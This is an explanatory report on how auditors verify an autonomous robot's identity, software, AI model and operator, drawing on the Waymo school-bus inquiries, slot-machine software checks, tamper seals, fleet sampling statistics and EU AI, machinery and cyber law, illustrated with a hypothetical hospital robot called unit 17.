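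The exchange also shows a limit to the companies' claim that their software can reject bad advice. A car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but when it asks a person to identify something because its software is uncertain, it has much less evidence to contradict the answer. Waymo says its cars sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed, so investigators would want to know the software's confidence level before it asked. They could also replay the sensor data with the answer changed to "Yes". If the simulated car stayed where it was, the agent's answer made the difference, but if it set off anyway, the software was also at fault.

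Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had played a part. The NTSB says the agent was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against Waymo's overseas staff. A delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly matter to a stationary car beside a stationary bus. The pictures that reached the agent and the time between question and answer would be more useful evidence, but the preliminary account includes neither. A blurred or badly framed picture would suggest that the equipment was at fault, while a clear one would suggest that the agent or the training was.

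The NTSB has since added to its investigation a 25 March incident in which a Waymo passed another Austin school bus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In September, its account of the January case was still preliminary and gave no probable cause. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the inquiry would take 12 to 14 months. Koopman expected 12 to 24 months in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, so the final report may not appear until 2027 or early 2028, and the NTSB can only make recommendations.

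NHTSA, which can act against a company, opened a further inquiry in November into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished fixing the software in November 2025. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is a weaker claim than having had no violations, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it.

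NHTSA wants to know whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Even a perfect software correction might not have prevented the January incident. To separate such cases from software failures, investigators would need to know, for each incident, which version was running, whether the car sent a request for help, and what answer it received before it moved.

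## Inspection by technicians

A technician who opens unit 17 can answer several questions that the earlier checks left open. For example, the technician can see any undeclared modem and its SIM card. The serial number on the main board shows whether a workshop has moved the board from another robot. The technician can also remove the storage and copy the software, without relying on the robot's own programs to identify it.

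An unexpected part inside a robot may have an ordinary purpose. The integrator linked the hospital's robots to its lifts, so a radio missing from the maker's parts list may be there to call them. Technicians also can't identify an AI model on a remote server by opening the casing, or tell who was steering the robot on an earlier day unless it kept a log.

Gambling regulators have done similar work for decades. Slot machines became computers in the 1980s, and criminals learned to alter their software, as Toms (2023) recounts in *Empowering Regulators with GAT*. Toms works for GLI, which tests gambling machines. GLI examines a program, certifies it and records its hash. An inspector can later check whether the program in a machine on the casino floor has the same hash.

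### Two ways to check a slot machine

Traditionally, the inspector switches the machine off, removes the storage and hashes the software on separate equipment. This is slow, handling can damage the storage, and the machine may not restart properly. A newer method uses an industry standard, the Gaming Authentication Terminal (GAT). The inspector connects a laptop, tells the machine to hash its own software, starts the same process on the next machine and comes back later for the results. Nobody has to open or reseal the circuit board compartment.

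Regulators have reason to like this, since the policy in Queensland OLGR's *Program Storage Device Verification* requires secure checks on demand and aims to minimise the resources they take. Guidance from AGCO, Ontario's gambling regulator, describes GAT as apparently the most common method.

With GAT, however, the inspector relies on the machine's own calculation. Toms answers that the hashing routine is part of the software, which somebody checked on separate equipment before installing it. That is a good reason to trust the machine on its first day. It is a weaker one a year later, when somebody may have replaced the software. Toms accepts that GAT is not third-party verification and recommends it alongside the traditional method. (GLI sells tools for both.)

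The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require machines to support GAT and to calculate an HMAC, a hash that also depends on a key. If the inspector chooses a new key each time, an altered program cannot return a stored answer, but it could still hash a hidden copy of the approved software. Nevada therefore requires machines to search their rewritable storage for unintended programs and stop play if they find any. The machine runs this search itself, so an altered program might interfere with it too.

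GAT also needs very little data to leave the machine. Toms's equipment list includes cables for RS-232, an old type of serial connection that is fast enough for a few 40-character hashes. At a common top speed of 115,200 bits per second, copying a 14-gigabyte file of AI model weights over such a cable would take two weeks. A technician who wants the robot's files themselves needs the storage or a much faster port.

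### An inspection in nine steps

Suppose unit 17 has run into a bed, and the hospital hires an outside technician to find out what is inside it. The inspection could go as follows:

1. Get written authority. It should name the unit, the parts the technician may open and the data they may copy. A leased robot may need its owner's consent as well as the hospital's. The hospital can exclude camera pictures of patients, but the technician then can't search that part of the storage for hidden programs. If somebody puts a compartment off limits on the morning of the visit, the report should mention it.

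2. Save the working memory, then cut the power. The memory contains the running programs and open network connections, and switching the robot off erases it. GLI's *Standards for Gaming Devices in Casinos* (2008) required makers to provide a way to download a slot machine's memory and load it onto another board for forensic examination, and a robot buyer could ask for the same. The data still come from the running system, so the report should label them a self-report. Disconnecting the radio links first stops anyone from deleting files remotely, but if the robot reacts by restarting, the memory is lost. Before any of this, staff should empty the drawers and raise the wheels off the floor.

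3. Photograph the robot, starting with its seals. A seal is a numbered sticker or tag that breaks when someone opens the casing. If a seal is intact but its number differs from the last report, somebody has opened the robot and resealed it. The New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement's *DGE Slot Machine Inspection Checklist* (2003) has a separate category for broken seals, and tells inspectors to list each program to be sealed with its position on the board.

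4. Compare the parts with the maker's list for this unit, including later repairs. A general list for the product type would show which parts to expect but not their serial numbers. The technician should photograph each number, because a tired person may copy it from the list instead of reading it off the part.

5. Copy the storage without changing it. A device called a write blocker passes on commands to read a drive and refuses commands to write to it. If the storage is soldered to the board, the technician may be able to start the robot's computer from an external drive. The New Zealand Gazette's *Gaming Machine Software Standards* (2002) suggested a floppy disk for this, which would check the whole storage. The method still relies on the robot's first start-up program. If the storage is encrypted, the hospital or the maker must supply the key, or the technician will have nothing to compare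 with the maker's files. Copying twice is a useful precaution, because two copies with different hashes point to a failing drive or to something that is still writing to it.

6. Hash the copy on the technician's own computer, and give the result to the hospital and the maker before anyone leaves. Nobody can then alter the copy unnoticed, including the technician. A laptop borrowed from the maker would defeat the purpose.

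7. Compare the individual files with reference values from a separate source. American voting machines offer a precedent. According to SLI Compliance's *Voting Systems vs. Slot Machines* (2018), the test laboratory hashes each component during certification, and the federal Election Assistance Commission supplies the list on request. A list from the company that installed the software is no use here.

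8. Close the robot, reseal it and test it. The technician records the new seal numbers and checks the brakes and obstacle sensors before the robot returns to the wards. Its log should now show the visit. The New Jersey Administrative Code requires slot machines to log open doors, power cycles and failed software checks. If a robot is supposed to do the same and its log does not show that the technician opened it, the log may have missed other people as well.

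9. Sign a report. It should give the hashes, photographs, tools and people present, as well as everything the technician couldn't read. Motor controllers often block copying, so there may be only a version number for them. A report that just states "passed" is hard to defend a year later.

### What a mismatch means

A hash of the whole drive will almost never match the maker's, because each robot stores its own maps and logs. The New Zealand standard required integrity checks to recognise and exclude such variable data. But someone could hide a program among the excluded files, so the technician should account for every file on the drive, including those with no reference value.

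The hospital also has to decide which files to check. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* defines control programs to include both software that determines wins and losses and software that verifies other software. For unit 17, a comparable list would cover the start-up programs, the driving program, any model weights on board, the speed settings, the address of the remote server and the keys from which the robot accepts commands.

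A file that does not match the current release may be an older version. The Colorado Division of Gaming's *Slot Machine Checklist* has inspectors compare a machine's software with the state's lists of approved, obsolete and revoked versions. *California inspects slots at tribal casinos* (2008) reports that 40% of machines in an inspection were running obsolete software. This figure does not measure cheating. The state's gambling commission warned that obsolete software could leave gamblers, tribes and the state short of money. Tribal representatives disagreed, and one lawyer said the software did not affect the integrity of the machines.

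Robots would probably produce many such results, because a robot that spends six weeks in a workshop may miss several updates. The report should therefore distinguish between current, outdated, withdrawn and unknown files. The unknown files deserve the most attention, though an unknown file may be an urgent fix that the maker forgot to list.

Inspectors of robots should insist on SHA-256 rather than the older SHA-1, which Nevada's on-demand check uses. In 2017, researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest maker could prepare two programs with the same hash, submit one for testing and install the other. An outsider can't use this weakness to imitate a program that somebody else wrote.

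### Scales, taximeters and cars

A shopkeeper with an altered scale can cheat every customer, so European authorities also protect the software in measuring instruments. Their association, WELMEC, publishes advisory rules in its *Software Guide* (2026), which covers instruments such as scales, taximeters and electricity meters. The maker has to either prevent changes or make sure they leave evidence. If a software change does not require a new official check of the instrument, the evidence must include the time, the identity of the software before and after, and the source of the new software if available. The evidence should last for the longest expected interval between inspections.

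WELMEC also has examiners try to replace parts of the instrument and check whether this leaves evidence. A hospital could ask for a laboratory to run the same test on robots before buying them. If the laboratory can exchange the main board without leaving a trace in the log, a repair workshop could do the same.

Physical seals have a weakness in this system because the guide makes the instrument's user responsible for regularly checking whether the seal is broken. The user of a scale may be the shopkeeper, who has the most to gain from breaking the seal. The seal deters cheating mainly because an inspector will also check it eventually.

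UN Regulation 156, which sets rules for software updates in cars, uses a version identifier called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation that the software has to satisfy. In an example from Zastrow (2021), a presentation from the carmaker Stellantis, a company changes steering software in a way that affects compliance with Regulation 79. The company applies for an extension of its approval, and the identifier changes from R79SWIN 0023 to 0024. At a car's periodic inspection, the authorities can check whether its software is authorised.

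The identifier is less precise than a hash. A proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, defines it as a number chosen by the manufacturer to represent the software relevant to the approval. Presumably an update that doesn't affect steering compliance could leave 0023 unchanged, so two cars with the same number may contain different files. WELMEC, by contrast, lists using one identifier for different versions of the same software as a form of attack. An inspector examining a robot would want both the number, to see which approval the maker is claiming, and a hash, to see which files are present.

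The car also reports its own number, so reading it is quick but not independent. In May 2026 a UN working group received a proposal to include the numbers in official approval forms, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Inspectors could then compare the number a car reports with the one on the form. This would not directly help them check the hospital's robots, because *UN Regulation No. 156* applies to categories of cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles.

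### Where robots are harder to inspect

Some gambling rules suit only software that rarely changes. A rule in the Florida Administrative Register requires storage that nobody can rewrite, which would be impractical for a robot that needs a security fix every few weeks. Even rules that allow for updates may not require a long enough record of them. Nevada requires a slot machine in a server-based system to keep a record of at least its last 100 software changes. A robot with five components, each updated every two weeks, would have 130 changes a year. If its log kept only the last 100, a technician who came once a year would find nearly three months of changes missing.

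Casinos also run games from servers, which regulators inspect. Nevada requires the server to be in a secure area, to check its programs at least every 24 hours and to keep the results for 90 days. AGCO's *Self-Authentication of Gaming Software on the Server* requires that an independent device or software be able to check the critical programs. Regulators can enforce these rules because a casino needs their licence. The hospital's technician has no such power over a hosting company, and a visit would show only what the server was running that day. For the rest of the year, the hospital would depend on attestation or on tests of the model's outputs.

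Model weights are also harder to interpret than a slot machine's program. A laboratory can calculate the share of stakes that a game should pay back. Nevada also requires machines that involve skill to compare the actual share with the theoretical one every 10,000 games, and to stop if the two differ by more than 4% three times in a row. Nobody can calculate from a file of weights how a robot should behave near a bed, and no single number measures whether it is behaving as approved. The usefulness of a matching hash therefore depends on the tests that somebody ran on that file.

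### The technician as a weak point

Ron Harris worked in the technology division of the Nevada Gaming Control Board, the state's casino regulator. Police arrested him in Atlantic City in January 1995 after he and an accomplice used confidential source code to win $100,000 at keno, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’*. He had also cheated at slot machines in Nevada, and he pleaded guilty to four counts of that in August 1996 and received a seven-year sentence, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Harris chronology*. The Las Vegas Sun's *Ex-Control Board lab boss open up file of Del Papa* (1999) credits Rex Carlson, who had run the regulator's games laboratory, with uncovering the Nevada scheme.

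Harris had access because of his job, so an identity check at the door would not have stopped him. A colleague recognised what he was doing, which took expertise. A hospital lacks this protection if it hires one technician and has nobody else who can judge the work.

Impersonation is a simpler risk. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Peppermill agrees to $1 million fine for spying on competition* reports that a Peppermill casino employee, with his managers' approval, used a technician's key to read the payout settings of slot machines at ten rival casinos. GGB News' *Peppermill pays for slot spying* explains that the same type of key opened machines throughout the industry and that anyone could buy one online, so having one was no evidence that the holder was a technician. Nor is knowing a service password that works on every robot of a product type. The hospital should expect a named person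 on a stated date, call the firm on an independently found number, and check an identity card that is valid only for that person.

A technician's employer matters, even though most technicians are honest. The maker's own staff usually know a robot best and are a sensible choice for inspecting a worn wheel. They have a conflict of interest when checking whether the maker installed the wrong software, because they might have to report their own employer. For the same reason, a workshop should not inspect its own repairs. A hospital can have the maker's technician take its robot apart while an outsider chooses what to examine, takes the photographs and keeps the copy of the software.

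Sending two technicians also makes bribery harder, at least if they don't share an employer. Nevada has a similar rule for game servers, which requires at least two people to take part before anyone gets administrator access. During an inspection, one technician can read out each serial number while the other checks it against the photograph, which also catches ordinary mistakes. Sending a second technician roughly doubles the labour, so the hospital might do it only for accidents and disputes. Rotating the technicians helps with routine visits, because someone who has inspected the same robots for five years may start to report what they remember instead of what they see. Replacing one member of a pair at a time keeps some of the experience.

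The gambling and measuring rules specify what inspectors have to do, but not how often inspectors miss something. A hospital can estimate that with blind re-inspection, in which a second technician examines the same robots without seeing the first report. Suppose technician A finds 18 discrepancies, technician B finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. A found 12 of B's 15, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. The estimated total is:

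18 × 15 / 12 = 22.5

Together the two technicians found 21 different discrepancies, so they probably missed one or two. This estimate assumes that each technician's misses are independent of the other's. If both used the maker's diagnostic tool and the tool doesn't list a certain radio, both would miss that radio and the estimate would be too low.

The hospital can also plant known discrepancies, such as a board with the wrong serial number, in robots that are out of service. If it plants 20 and a technician finds them all, the technician's true miss rate could still be almost 14%, because someone with that rate would find all 20 about 5% of the time.

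Even a thorough inspection loses value if nobody can show what happened to the evidence afterwards. A chain of custody is the record of who held a machine, part or data copy, from the inspection or seizure to the final report. Each entry must include the item, its seal number, the time and the signatures of the people who handed it over and received it. If a courier signs for unit 17's main board at 11:40 and a laboratory half an hour away receives it at 16:20, someone should explain the four-hour delay.

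A gap in custody matters less for a data copy if both sides recorded its hash before the gap, because the laboratory can hash the copy again and show that it is unchanged. The hash does not show whether somebody looked at the patients' pictures. Most circuit boards have no comparable check. An intact seal and good photographs help, but a lawyer can reasonably ask whether someone altered the board on the way.

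### Keeping a robot's identity through repairs

Ordinary repairs probably invalidate more identities than fraud does. Suppose a workshop replaces unit 17's main board with a new one of the same type. The robot drives as before, but the new board has a different security chip and key. The pharmacy door no longer recognises the robot, the attestation verifier still lists the old key, and the maker's record still gives the old board's serial number.

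Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Slot machines*, replacing an approved component with an identical one does not count as a modification. That makes sense if the concern is whether the game is fair. But two boards of the same type can identify different robots, so they are not interchangeable when the concern is a robot's identity.

The hospital therefore needs a fixed rule for whether "unit 17" means the frame or the board. The frame is the more practical choice, because workshops seldom replace it. The hospital can stamp the number on the frame and keep a dated list of every board installed in it. An investigator can then find out which key the robot had on 14 October.

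The workshop should also have the maker revoke the old key before issuing a certificate for the new one. If the old key stays valid and the workshop reuses the board, another robot could identify itself as unit 17. Unit 17 can't open any doors in the meantime, but it doesn't need to while it is in the workshop. Once it has its new certificate, the hospital has to update the verifier's list and any register entry, as China's rules on humanoid robots require when a workshop replaces a key part. A second person should test the robot at a real door before it goes back to work.

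Reinstalling the software leaves the key intact in its chip, but it may erase the log, restore an old speed limit or bring back a login that the hospital had cancelled. The technician should copy the log first, then record the time, the versions before and after, and the source of the new software, as WELMEC asks.

If the hospital has 20 robots and each needs a new board every two years, workshops will replace ten boards a year. If they forget the paperwork for one in ten, three robots could have a wrong record after three years. A technician who later finds an unknown serial number will then have trouble telling an unrecorded repair from a deliberate swap.

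Spare and test machines need records too. According to the Las Vegas Sun, investigators said workers at the Orleans casino printed winning tickets on test machines in a back room, using software that made the test machines appear to be machines on the casino floor that were actually switched off. A robot workshop may have a legitimate need for a test bench that can present a customer's unit number. The hospital should ask which benches can do this and whether their keys work outside the workshop.

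### Access to diagnostic tools

Sometimes a technician needs the maker's own diagnostic tool to read a motor controller's version, or to clear the error that appears after someone opens the casing. The maker can refuse to supply the tool, supply it only to approved workshops, or charge so much that no independent technician buys it. Owners of farm machinery have fought such restrictions for years. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission and two states sued the tractor maker Deere, alleging that it gave only its authorised dealers a fully functional repair tool. Deere rejected the allegations.

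Makers do have serious arguments. A tool that can raise a robot's speed limit or replace its keys is dangerous in the wrong hands, and the Peppermill case shows how easily service equipment spreads. An official of the Nevada regulator said that the key in that case let its holder read information but not fix a game. However, Northern Nevada Business Weekly reported that it could also change a machine's payout setting, though there was no evidence that the employee had done so.

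Most of this objection disappears if the inspector's tool can read data but not change it. An inspector needs versions, serial numbers and hashes, and has no reason to change a speed limit. UN Regulation 156 requires this kind of read access for vehicles that do not store the RXSWIN themselves. Their software versions must be easily readable through a standard electronic interface, according to the text on Lexploria. GAT works similarly for slot machines, whose makers must support a common protocol wherever the regulator requires it.

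Toms suggests wording for such a demand: from a given date, the regulator reserves the right to use GAT, and every new machine must support it unless the regulator grants a waiver in advance. A hospital could put a similar clause in its next purchase contract. It would have much less leverage to demand this for robots it already owns. Toms warns that replacing an entire casino floor with compatible machines may take years.

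Until then, the technician may have to accept the maker's tool and test it. The hospital could take a spare robot, install an older release on one motor controller and ask the maker's representative to read the versions without telling them about the change. If the tool shows the current release for every controller, it may be displaying the versions listed in the maker's database rather than those installed on the robot.

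## Planning an audit and judging the combined evidence

Opening a robot can take a technician most of a day, and many questions can be answered without doing so. How much checking is worthwhile depends on the harm a false claim could cause and on whether anyone would gain from making one.

If unit 17 is blocking a pavement, a passer-by needs only the name and telephone number on the casing, because a wrong name would waste only one call. A nurse about to load morphine needs more evidence, because a thief could send a lookalike to steal the drug. The signed challenge, timed replies and requested turn at the ward door suit that risk and take little time. Before the hospital lets its robots carry blood at night with few staff around, it should also have attestation reports, a test of the AI model's outputs and a list of everyone who can steer the robots. An injury justifies a full inspection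 with a chain of custody, because somebody may repair the robot before anyone can inspect it again.

The table gives rough ratings for each method at its best.

| Method | Unit | Product type | Software and AI model | Controller | Accountable operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register lookup | Weak | Fair | None | None | Fair, if current |
| Signed challenge, timing and requested turn | Strong | Fair | None | None | None |
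| Hardware attestation | Fair | Weak | Strong, for the files it measures | None | None |
| Tests of outputs | None | None | Fair, for the AI model | None | None |
| Network, command and staffing records | None | None | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Opening the casing | Strong | Strong | Strong, for files on board | Weak | None |
| Lease, insurance and handover notes | Weak | Weak | None | None | Strong |

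An investigator should choose the column first. For example, opening the casing wastes money if the only question is who pays for the cyclist's bicycle.

Small doubts also add up. If an audit establishes each of the five claims with 98% certainty, and the possible errors are unrelated, the chance that all five are true is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. A single verdict of "verified" would hide this, so each claim needs its own result.

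### Drawing a sample from a fleet

Suppose the integrator runs 200 robots in ten hospitals, 20 in each, and 10 of the 200 have altered software. If an auditor inspects n robots chosen at random, the chance of missing all ten is:

C(190, n) / C(200, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For n = 51 the result is 4.9%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered robot. If each inspection detects only 95% of alterations, the chance falls to about 94%.

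An auditor who finds nothing in 51 inspections can say that ten or more altered robots are unlikely. If only four were altered, the same sample would miss all of them 30% of the time, and it would miss a single altered robot 74.5% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding a single altered robot, the auditor would have to inspect 190 of the 200, or 19 of the 20 in one hospital. Sampling therefore saves a lot of work when the auditor is looking for widespread alteration, but very little when looking for a single altered robot.

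The auditor has to draw the sample. An operator that knew which ten robots had altered software could leave them out, and the inspections could not find any of them. Even an honest operator might offer the robots easiest to spare, such as those just back from the workshop.

The auditor also needs a complete list of robots to sample from, because a robot missing from the list can't be selected. The operator's list should agree with the maker's certificates, the invoices and the insurance policy. It is best to draw the sample on the morning of the visit, since a week's notice gives the operator enough time to reinstall the approved software. If the operator says a selected robot is away for repair, the auditor should inspect it at the workshop or record it as uninspected. Substituting another robot would let the operator influence the sample.

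To save travel, an auditor might pick three hospitals at random and inspect all 60 robots there. That is more than 51 inspections, but if a careless workshop altered ten robots at a single hospital, the auditor has only a 30% chance of finding them.

### What a failed check means

Suppose that 2% of robots have altered software, and that a check detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 robots, 200 are altered, of which 190 fail the check and 10 pass. Of the 9,800 unaltered robots, 98 fail and 9,702 pass. A robot that fails therefore has a 66% chance (190/288) of being altered, and one that passes has about a 0.1% chance (10/9,712).

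The 66% depends on how common alterations are. If only one robot in a thousand were altered, a robot that failed the check would have about a 9% chance of being altered. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of checks. In a fleet with no altered robots, 51 checks would produce at least one failure 40% of the time.

A failure is therefore a reason to run a different check before accusing anyone. If a second, unrelated check has the same error rates, the odds formula gives a chance of alteration that rises from 66% to 99.5% if the robot fails again and falls to about 9% if it passes.

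These figures hold only if the two checks go wrong for unrelated reasons. The signed challenge at the door and the attestation report may both depend on certificates that the maker signed with one key. Suppose each check misses 5% of altered robots. If the misses are unrelated, 0.25% of altered robots pass both, and the chance of alteration after two passes is about 1 in 19,000. But if somebody has stolen the maker's key and 4% of altered robots pass both checks using certificates made with it, the chance after two passes is about 1 in 1,200, hardly better than the 1 in 970 after a single pass.

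To test whether two checks are independent, the auditor can ask what single theft, mistake or bribe would make both pass. One such failure at the maker could compromise both its diagnostic tool and its list of reference values. Faking both a shop's camera footage and a contractor's invoices would take two separate deceptions.

### When two results on unit 17 disagree

Suppose the hospital has unit 17 audited before extending the robot's rounds into the night. The door checks and the serial numbers inside the casing identify the same unit and product type. The lease and the insurance policy both name the hospital. The network records and the contractor's invoices fit the log of takeovers.

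The evidence on the AI model conflicts. The hosting company has supplied an attestation report with the correct hash for the language model that answers visitors. But in a test of 200 real replies from last month, 14 were odd, which is above the threshold of eight.

Both results could be true, so the auditor shouldn't average them or simply believe the one with the stronger mathematics. The attestation report covers one server at one moment, while the replies come from a whole month, so a second server may have answered some of the visitors. Undisclosed settings on the first server could also explain the odd replies, but then those replies would probably be spread over the day.

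The auditor therefore sorts the replies by time. Twelve of the 14 odd replies came between 11:00 and 13:00, when only 50 of the 200 exchanges took place. If they were spread evenly across the exchanges, only three or four would fall in those hours. A technician's copy of the robot's connection log shows that the robot often connected during that period to a server whose public key is not in the attestation report. The hosting company then explains that a second server handles some of the traffic at busy times and still runs the previous release.

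The auditor can now report that the declared model was running on the first server but not on the second. The audit has not established whether the company meant to deceive anyone. The hospital can demand attestation from both servers and have its robots refuse to connect to any other server. If the odd replies had been spread evenly across the two servers, the auditor would have repeated the test under the host's actual settings. If those settings had not explained the replies either, the auditor should have reported the claim as unresolved.

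### When a result expires

An audit describes a robot as it was on certain dates, and some events make part of the result void.

| Event | Claims to check again | Least that the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| Update to software or AI model | Software and AI model | Get new reference values; repeat attestation and output tests |
| Repair | Unit, product type, software | Compare serial numbers and seals; repeat the door checks |
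| Sale, or a lease that begins or ends | Accountable operator, controller | Read the new papers; correct the register; cancel old accounts |
| New remote contractor | Controller | List every account and key again; compare new logs with invoices |

Smaller changes can matter too. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes an advisory chatbot that looked up its answers in a collection of 84,000 documents. Its operator rebuilt the collection every week without reassessing the system, and over three rebuilds the share of false answers to a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Comparing hashes detected the first rebuild. Paul and Nandy describe a similar case and argue that it would never trigger a new assessment under the EU's AI Act, because the model's weights stay the same. For unit 17, the equivalent would be a new map or rewritten instructions, so the hospital should have those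 files hashed as well.

Some changes leave no record, so the hospital also needs to audit at fixed intervals. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a review of research, found no formal requirements for how often to audit medical AI. If the maker sends a software update every fortnight, a yearly audit is out of date within two weeks. The yearly audit should therefore test whether each update triggers a new check.

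Automatic monitoring can cover some of the time between audits. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a specification for it. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes the specification as turning legal requirements into measurable criteria that software tracks continuously. Such monitoring could detect a changed file within minutes, but it would probably not detect that a lease had ended.

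### What the report must state

According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an audit report should state the claim, evidence a reader can trace, the limits of the auditor's access and the conditions for reassessment. For unit 17, a useful finding might read: "At 10:20 on 3 November, unit 17's security chip reported the declared driving software. We did not read the motor controllers. The next update voids this finding." The report should also give each test's error rates, or say they are unknown, and explain how the auditor drew any sample.

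A limited scope can exclude the most important part of a system. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) tries out an audit method on Meridian, an invented company that has reasonably orderly general records but no defined procedures for teleoperation. Meridian also leaves its fleet's communication network out of the scope of its AI management system, though that network carries the commands and stop messages. A hospital that saw only a certificate for the management system might assume that somebody had examined the network.

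### Who audits, who pays and who grants access

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the integrator chooses it, pays it and can replace it next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about the companies that develop the most capable AI models, recommends several safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People who move between industry and auditing, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new role. The paper also calls urgently for other ways to pay auditors.

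For the 200 robots, the ten hospitals could share the cost and appoint the auditor together. But if a patient is injured and the hospital is itself being examined, it shouldn't choose the auditor either. An insurer or a regulator could choose instead and bill the hospital.

An outside auditor can still do a weak audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits on who performs them, what technical system they run on and what evidence they use. According to the paper, ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, covers only who performs the audit. An impartial auditor could therefore satisfy that criterion and still rely on documents the operator supplied.

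Access often depends on several firms. The hospital can let an auditor into the corridor, but the hosting company controls the server and the contractor keeps the badge records. The hospital should include audit access in each contract before it needs an audit. If a firm still refuses, the report should name that firm and the claim the auditor could not check.

### Auditing a hospital robot for the AI Act

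Few audits of robots have been published. Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026), in *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, applied a new audit framework to robots that clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals. Such robots learn their control policies through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, much of it in simulation. The framework turns legal duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into specific audit criteria.

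They mainly warn that evidence from simulation does not guarantee that a robot is safe in a real building. A policy that never damages a simulated duct may damage a real one that is dustier or has a bent edge. They conclude that existing audit methods, which mostly come from ordinary software and other kinds of machine learning, are insufficient for robots. Responsibility was also spread over several parties, as it is for unit 17. In this one use case, audits helped most when they began early in development, which is a reason for the hospital to ask for audit evidence before it buys.

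Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, are more optimistic about existing methods for software. Their survey lists software auditing among the practices that carry over unchanged from digital AI, and hardware auditing as a new requirement. That division works for comparing hashes but less well for judging a control policy, because a machine running the same file can behave differently when its wheels are worn.

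### Permission for one robot, one task and one site

A robot that passes every identity check may still not be fit for a particular job. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose a scheme in which each permission, or "grant", covers one identified robot, one class of task and one site. A robot with a grant for moving boxes in a warehouse would need another grant to deliver meals in a care home.

The scheme has three layers. A test from Google DeepMind first checks whether the AI model respects physical safety limits. An independent body then scores the whole robot on eight abilities. Finally, the site's operator and a named responsible person issue the grant, which also sets how much the robot may do alone, how much physical contact it may have with people and how it may learn. For example, if the robot helps people physically, someone must supervise it live.

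In the paper's example, a care home wants a robot to deliver meals. Its weighted average score is 857, but it scores only 720 for handling unfamiliar situations, below an illustrative minimum of 750. It therefore starts with a provisional grant under closer supervision. To earn more autonomy, it needs:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours
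- the correct fallback procedure in at least 98% of cases
- no unresolved incident involving a minor injury, a near miss or anything worse

If its performance later falls below the requirements, the scheme automatically suspends the grant and lowers the robot's autonomy by one level.

The second threshold allows one intervention in 400 hours, which is too few to measure the rate well. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs them four times as often as the limit would still pass about 9% of the time, and a robot exactly at the limit would fail 26% of the time. Eide and Holt say that nobody has validated their proposed thresholds.

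Tying permission to a task and a site is still useful because it gives the hospital a reason to reassess unit 17 when it moves from carrying linen to carrying medicines. But the permission is only as reliable as the identification of the robot, and the paper leaves how to attest software versions to later work. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its authors' company, Wybe Labs, developed the second and third layers. The site operator helps grant the permission, so another party should check the hours and interventions used to justify it.

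### What European law requires

Three EU laws are relevant to robots, and each has its own dates. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems have duties that include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. Eide and Holt note that working near people or in a hospital does not by itself make a robot high-risk. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, says a provider must register a high-risk system in an EU database and the hospital must verify the registration before using the system.

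The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties. According to SCAND's *EU AI Act Compliance Audit*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Transparency duties, such as disclosing certain interactions with AI, have applied since 2 August 2026. It is less clear which robots the 2028 date covers. TestDevLab's *EU AI Act Audit* lists machinery under it, while Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* (2026) discusses whether an exemption for machinery extends to surgical robots. A maker should check the amended Act before relying on either date.

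The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the website Failure First. It is mainly about health and safety, and *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* notes that it treats supervision as crucial for autonomous robots. Intertek's *Responsible Robotics* (2025) warns that changing a machine's software or settings after delivery, or linking it to a larger system, can now bring new responsibilities. The integrator that connected unit 17 to the hospital's lifts would have to consider this for its next installation.

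The Cyber Resilience Act covers a robot's control system and communication parts. According to CMS's *Physical AI*, makers have had to report actively exploited security flaws since 11 September 2026, with deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. The remaining duties, including conformity assessment and a list of software components, apply from 11 December 2027. A technician could use that list to spot a program that doesn't belong.

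Makers may often assess their own products. The AI Act allows this, under the name "internal control", for some high-risk systems and requires a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a government, for others. *Bringing AI legally compliant into practice* says that missing European standards are pushing more systems towards outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body if self-learning software performs a safety function, and lets makers assess most other machines. Experts quoted in the same article want a clearer definition of self-learning behaviour. A braking system that learned from each day's trips would probably count as self-learning, but the fixed braking program on unit 17 probably would not. The Cyber Resilience Act also lets makers assess most products and reserves outside assessment for more critical ones.

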